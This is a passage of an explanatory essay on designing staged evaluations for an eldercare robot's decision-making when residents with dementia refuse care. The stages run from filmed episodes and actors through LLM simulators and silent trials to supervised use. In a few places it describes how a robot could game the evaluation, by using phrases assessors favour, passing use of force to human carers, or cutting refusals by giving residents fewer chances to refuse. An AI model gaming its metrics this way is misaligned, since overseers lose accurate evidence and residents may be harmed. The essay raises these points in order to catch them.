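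Both precautions are reasonable, but they remove the episodes that would test a reasoner hardest. Researchers might keep recording through some distress if the representative had agreed beforehand and an independent person could stop the camera at any time. For washing and using the toilet, they might record only sound. They should also log every episode they couldn't film and why, so that readers can see what the test lacks. They would also have to watch for residents who are objecting only to the camera and would otherwise accept the wash.

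Pilnick and colleagues can't share their recordings, again for ethical reasons. If that is typical, developers would have to send their reasoner to the institution that holds the recordings for testing. This would also help keep the test episodes out of the reasoner's training data.

### Three questions at every pause

The film would stop at several points. Each time, before it resumed, the reasoner would describe what is happening, what information it lacks, and what it would do next.

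Good places to stop the toothbrush recording would be at "be quickly then", when the woman first lets go of the brush, at "I don't want to", and at the shout. At the first stop, a sensible answer might be that she seems to be agreeing grudgingly, that nobody has checked whether her mouth hurts, and that the carer should offer her the brush and wait. A reasoner would have misread her if it reported a firm refusal at that point, or if it still reported agreement after the shout.

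Researchers could also give the reasoner the same film with two versions of the care notes, one in which the resident has always disliked washing in the evening and one in which she used to take pride in going to bed clean. If the reasoner gives the same answers both times, it probably isn't using what staff know about her. These episodes are partly invented, so researchers should report them separately.

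Residents' representatives, care staff and ethicists would judge the answers in separate groups. They shouldn't know how the episode ended, because a good outcome can make a careless decision look wise. Some people with dementia could also be judges. When Pilnick and colleagues evaluated a training course for hospital staff, two people with early dementia helped rate the emotional tone of filmed encounters.

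Averaging the groups' verdicts would hide disagreements between them. In this invented example, ten people from each group say whether an action is acceptable:

| Action | Representatives | Care staff | Ethicists | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep encouraging her | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Stop and try later | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 60% |

The two actions have the same overall approval, but most representatives object to the first. Researchers should therefore publish all three figures for each episode. When opinion is evenly split, a reasoner should lose marks for failing to identify the case as contested, but not for which side it chooses.

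### What a recording leaves out

A more basic limit is that a recording shows only what followed from the carer's actual choice. A reasoner might have stopped at the woman's first "I don't want to", but her carer carried on. If the carer had stopped, the woman might have calmed down, or she might have walked out anyway. Judges can say whether they would have preferred stopping, but they can't observe its result.

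Statisticians have a partial remedy called off-policy evaluation, which *AI as an intervention* recommends for clinical AI along with silent trials. One version uses the episodes in which carers happened to do what the program would have done, and gives more weight to those from situations where carers rarely did it. As an invented example, take 100 refused washes and a robot that would always stop:

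| | Mild refusals | Severe refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 50 | 50 |
| Carer stopped | 18 | 2 |
| Resident was calm five minutes later | 15 | 0 |

Residents calmed down in 15 of the 20 episodes in which the carer stopped, or 75%. But carers mostly stopped when the refusal was mild. Giving mild and severe refusals equal weight, as in the full set, produces a lower estimate:

(15/18 + 0/2) / 2 ≈ 42%

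Even this is shaky, because the estimate for all 50 severe refusals depends on two episodes. The method also corrects only for differences that somebody recorded, such as severity, and it gives no estimate for an act that no carer tried. Since every carer who stopped was human, the method can't show how residents would respond to a robot that stopped.

### Trained actors

The second stage needs a resident who responds to the robot. Pilnick and colleagues trained actors to play hospital patients with dementia, basing each role on a real patient in their films. The actors studied the film, transcripts and written notes on how the patient spoke. They trained for a day, then had a week to develop their responses before the course, where staff practised short tasks with them, such as washing the patient's face or offering a drink.

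In one scenario, the actor had to refuse a sip of water at least twice before they could agree, so that the trainee could practise different ways of asking. This is sensible in training, but in a test it would reward a robot for asking three times. A test actor should respond to what the robot does, perhaps softening if it waits or asks about pain, and getting angrier if it repeats itself. Researchers should base these responses on filmed refusals where they can.

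Some evidence suggests that carers behave normally with actors. Shaw, Knox and colleagues (2022), in *ESTABLISHING THE VALIDITY OF SIMULATION TO CAPTURE ELDERSPEAK COMMUNICATION IN DEMENTIA CARE*, recorded ten nursing staff with a real patient and in three simulations, where the patient was a manikin, a young nursing assistant or a trained older actor. The amount of elderspeak did not differ significantly between real care and any simulation, and staff found the older actor the most realistic. With ten people, the study could easily have missed a real difference. It also examined the carers' behaviour, whereas a test of robots depends on whether the actors behave like residents.

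People may also adapt their behaviour to the marking scheme. *Using conversation analysis to inform role play and simulated interaction* describes a comparison of real police interviews with role plays used for assessment. In a role play, officers followed advice on building rapport by inviting the suspect to use their first names, but they didn't do this in the real interviews. A developer could similarly give a robot phrases that assessors like. Scoring the resident's response as well as the robot's words would make such phrases less rewarding.

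### Simulated nursing homes

Actors are expensive and can't play the same resident every day for months. Agent-based simulation, in which many small programs interact, is better suited to long periods and whole homes. Shaukat, Hiller and colleagues (2021) created *SimDem* partly because real data on people with dementia are hard to collect. Its simulated residents walk to appointments and sometimes lose their way. A smartwatch gives them directions and calls a nurse if the directions keep failing.

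In *Towards Measuring "Ethicality" of an Intelligent Assistive System*, Shaukat, Põder and colleagues (2023) used SimDem to score different settings of the watch on autonomy and other values. They define autonomy as the percentage of time when a nurse isn't guiding the resident. They argue that testing on real people would be expensive and ethically questionable, whereas a simulation can even include residents who get no help.

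In their experiments, each hint from the watch had a 20% chance of working. If the watch gives one hint before calling a nurse, it will need to call 80% of the time. If it gives five, it will need to call about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Giving more hints therefore reduces guidance by nurses and raises the autonomy score.

The result depends on how autonomy and safety are measured. *Ethical Compliance Quantification*, a poster on the same method, includes a second measure that counts every hint and every guided walk as a violation of autonomy. By that measure, more hints made autonomy worse. The poster's two measures of safety also gave conflicting results. With more hints, residents were left disoriented without help more often, but they took less time on average to find their way again.

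A bigger problem for testing refusals is that SimDem's residents never refuse a nurse's help, and repeated hints don't make them more annoyed. Shaukat and colleagues planned to add anger, frustration and refusal later. SimDem does measure how much nurse time each strategy takes, which would be useful in a home where one resident's refusal keeps others waiting.

In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance*, Yuan, Hasnaeen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot's decision program on a simulated person who does get angry. Four yes/no values record whether she is forgetful, confused, angry or disengaged, and GPT-4o turns them into her speech and gestures. The robot can encourage her, give a hint, give an instruction or do nothing.

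If the robot does nothing, an angry person always stays angry. An encouraging remark, such as "Keep at it", cuts the chance that she is still angry at the next step to 5%. Hints and instructions don't affect her anger. A robot trained on this person could learn that encouragement almost always ends anger, but the woman with the toothbrush became furious while her carer was reassuring her.

Yuan and colleagues based the probabilities on qualitative observations and call them simplifications. They were mainly modelling people with early or moderate dementia doing tasks such as shopping, so they didn't design the program for a struggle over mouth care. Their program still shows how a simulated resident can be as simplified as the Value Driven Agent's perceptions.

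### Language models as residents

Newer simulators let a language model decide more of the resident's behaviour. In *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living*, Gangaraju, Wung and colleagues (2026) used gpt-5-mini to play a person with Alzheimer's disease. The user chooses the disease stage, care setting and activity, then replies as the carer.

Fourteen people with relevant backgrounds rated the realism of 112 of the simulated person's turns from 1 to 5. The average stayed between about 3.5 and 4 as conversations went on. Ratings averaged 4.2 for taking medicines in early dementia and about 3.3 for meals in middle and late dementia, but each of these figures comes from only one or two sessions.

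The raters' comments are more informative than the averages. The raters commented on 20 turns and said the person was too compliant in five. Some of the least realistic turns contradicted the setting, such as by having a resident in assisted living keep her own medicines when staff would normally store them. The model also sees only the recent conversation, which ends by the tenth turn, so a session can't show how a bad wash on Monday affects what happens on Wednesday.

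In *DemMA*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to simulate patients, using 2,709 synthetic dialogues covering nine dementia profiles. The model produces words, sounds and movements, which can include pushing the caregiver away. Human experts gave it an average of 3.7 out of 5 for how faithfully it simulated patients, while three language models gave it between 4.15 and 4.29. Song and colleagues conclude that the language models are useful for comparing simulators but tend to overrate them.

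The experts considered DemMA weakest at matching words to actions. This matters for refusals because a resident may say little and clench her mouth. Song and colleagues also warn that synthetic dialogues may leave out rare behaviours and the peculiarities of individual carers and patients.

### Keeping stylization out of the simulator

A high realism score doesn't establish that a simulator can test a robot, because a simulated resident might sound convincing in every sentence and still be far too easy to persuade. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in customer service. It had 31 simulators and 451 people bring the same 165 tasks to the same AI agent, which succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators were generally more cooperative than people and quicker to supply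 information. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people.

The choice of simulator matters too. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Newer models may behave differently, but Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models weren't reliably better simulators. When they tried to improve one with a prompt based on their findings, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

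Customers role-playing a flight change are very different from residents with advanced dementia, so these figures don't carry over to care. But an overly cooperative simulator would especially damage a test of refusals, and Gangaraju and colleagues' raters noticed the same fault.

Ordinary realism checks may miss other faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which simulated users gave one selected agent more favourable feedback. The bias changed the agents' scores and ranking, but none of the four sets of checks detected it.

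The best answer to these problems is to compare simulated residents with film that wasn't used to build them. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping separate human conversations for improving a simulator and for evaluating it. In care, researchers could give the simulator a filmed carer's words and check whether it resists about as often as the real residents did. They could also change only whether the carer uses normal talk or elderspeak. Residents in the 2009 films resisted more after elderspeak, so if a simulated resident reacts the same way to both, researchers can't use it to detect when a robot's elderspeak is provoking refusals.

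Researchers could also run each reasoner against several simulators, including one that is deliberately hard to persuade, and check that the reasoners rank in the same order each time. They could then repeat a sample of the episodes with actors. Even so, simulation is better at finding faults than at ruling them out. It might expose a robot that asks a resident the same question 15 times, but a robot that doesn't do this in simulation may still do it with real residents.

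### Running silently beside staff

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines silent evaluation as testing a program in its intended clinical setting without affecting patients' care or the institution's work. Developers freeze the program before the trial so that they can't correct it along the way, and it then processes new cases as they arrive. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

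Teams have different ways of keeping a program from influencing care. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an AI that reads chest X-rays in the NHS. Clinicians never saw its outputs, and the team reviewed them afterwards. In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), five nurses and five junior doctors tried a chatbot that answers questions about care around surgery. They made their own decisions first, then asked the chatbot and recorded whether it agreed.

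Hiding an eldercare reasoner's output is safer, because staff who see its advice today may treat the same resident differently tomorrow. Staff would give care as usual while the reasoner received live data and logged what it would have done. This would expose problems that edited film can hide, such as late care notes, a curtain across the camera or two residents talking at once. It would also show how many alerts the reasoner would send in a day. The only exception should be when the reasoner detects a possible emergency. An independent person should then see the alert and be able to call for help.

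A silent trial has some of the same limits as a recording. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent trial can't directly show whether a program changes clinicians' workload. The limits are greater in personal care, because an X-ray stays the same whatever the program recommends, but a resident responds to whoever is washing her, and in a silent trial that is still the human carer.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that silent evaluation in healthcare has no formal guidance, although the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* describes a project to develop some. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says silent studies will probably qualify for a faster ethics review in the United States. A faster review may suit a program that reads existing scans, but a study that puts a camera in a resident's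 bathroom should get a full review. The guide also requires developers to test the program with difficult inputs before the next stage. For a care robot, these could include a blocked camera, a coughing fit and a resident who speaks another language.

### Supervised use

Some robot researchers have planned tests in stages before. Shim and Arkin, in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, designed a robot to protect the dignity of people with Parkinson's disease and their carers. They planned to start with an expert review, then show simulation videos to focus groups of patients and carers, and finally test the robot in a clinic. The paper reports only the expert review.

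That review was useful because the expert, an occupational therapy specialist, said the robot's interventions needed changing so they didn't blame patients. But the revised rules still treat staying until the end of a therapy session as the patient's duty. If the patient leaves, the robot asks them to come back and continue. The woman who walked away from the toothbrush would probably not have welcomed being asked back, and a focus group might have pointed out this problem.

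In supervised use, a carer would stay in the room and be able to stop the robot at once. The robot would begin with reminders and offers of a drink, and would touch residents only after doing well for some time without touching them. Its results need to be compared with a baseline, and a good one is the same robot with a simple rule to stop and fetch a carer at any sign of refusal, because the reasoner is unnecessary if it can't improve on that rule.

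Researchers should randomly assign residents or whole homes to one of the two versions, rather than alternating versions from day to day. If the reasoner frightened a resident on Monday, she might refuse the robot running the simple rule on Tuesday, and that refusal would be wrongly counted against the simple rule.

### What to measure

The trial should report each outcome separately, because in a single total, more completed washes could offset the use of force.

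| Outcome | How to measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Minutes with visible distress, coded by observers who don't know which version is running | A resident who has given up may look calm |
| Force | Whether anyone held or moved the resident against resistance, and for how long | The robot may fetch a carer who then uses force |
| Care completed | Full, partial or none, and whether it could have waited | Hidden medicine looks like success |
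| Needless alerts | Alerts that staff reviewers say needed no action, per resident per day | Staff may start ignoring all alerts |
| Missed emergencies | Urgent events with no alert within a set time | Checking only the alerts will never find them |
| Later refusals | Share of care attempts that the resident refuses over the next seven days | The robot may have made it harder to refuse |

Observers should count every use of force until the episode ends, no matter who uses it. Otherwise a robot could appear to avoid force by handing every struggle to a care assistant. To find missed emergencies, researchers would have to search incident reports, hospital transfer records and care notes independently of the robot's log. Too many alerts are a familiar problem in clinical AI, and *TRIAGE* lists alert fatigue and overloaded workflows among the harms a new system can introduce.

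Seven days of follow-up would cover the resident's next few washes and dressing changes, and would begin to provide the probabilities required for a sequential model.

### How many episodes are enough

Before the trial starts, researchers need to define a serious error. It might be continuing to touch a resident who is clearly objecting when nothing is urgent, or failing to call for help in an emergency. Even if the robot makes no such error in the trial, its true error rate may not be zero. With no errors in *n* independent episodes, the upper 95% bound on the rate is:

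1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 episodes this is about 1%. If the true error rate were higher, 300 episodes without an error would happen less than 5% of the time.

Episodes from the same resident aren't independent, however. A robot that understands Mrs A's gestures on Monday will probably understand them on Tuesday, so Tuesday adds less new evidence. With *m* episodes per resident and a within-resident correlation of ρ, the total has to be divided by the design effect:

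1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 20 residents, 15 episodes each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.2, or 3.8. The 300 episodes then count as about 79 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 3.8%.

| Residents | Episodes each | Total episodes | Effective number | Upper bound with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 214 | 1.4% |
| 20 | 15 | 300 | 79 | 3.8% |
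| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 93 | 3.2% |
| 76 | 15 | 1,140 | 300 | 1.0% |

Adding residents helps much more than filming the same ones for longer. With 20 residents and this correlation, the effective sample size can't exceed 100 however long the trial runs, so the bound can't fall below about 3%.

In a home with three refusal episodes a day, an error rate of 1% would mean a serious error about once a month, and a rate of 3.8% would mean one about every nine days. These are the highest rates that are plausible given the results, and the real rates could be much lower.

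The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. A trial without serious errors gives no direct evidence of how such errors cluster, so researchers might have to estimate the correlation from smaller mistakes. Residents in the same home also share staff and routines, which would probably reduce the effective number further.

Emergencies need a separate calculation because most episodes don't contain one. If 15 of 300 episodes contained an emergency and the robot caught all 15, the upper bound on its rate of missed emergencies would still be about 18%, even if the 15 were independent. Researchers would therefore have to test this ability mainly by staging emergencies with actors.

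### Results that would count as failure

Researchers should publish their criteria for failure before the first stage, when they don't yet know which ones the reasoner will meet. Any of these results should stop it from moving on:

- On film, it is as confident about ambiguous episodes as about clear ones, or it gives the same advice when the care notes change what the resident wants.
- Representatives consistently reject actions that staff accept, and the developers report only the average.
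- It beats other reasoners with one simulated resident but loses to them with another, or with actors.
- In the silent trial, it would have missed an emergency that staff caught, or sent more alerts than they could answer.
- Under supervision, it keeps touching a resident who is clearly objecting when nothing is urgent. One such episode is enough.
- It completes more care than the simple rule, but residents are more distressed or refuse more often in the following week.
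- Refusals fall because residents have fewer chances to say no.
- It does well on average but badly with residents who can't speak.

A trial can also be too small to be conclusive. If the home requires a serious error rate below 1%, a perfect record with 20 residents doesn't show that the robot meets that requirement, so the robot should stay under supervision while researchers recruit more residents.
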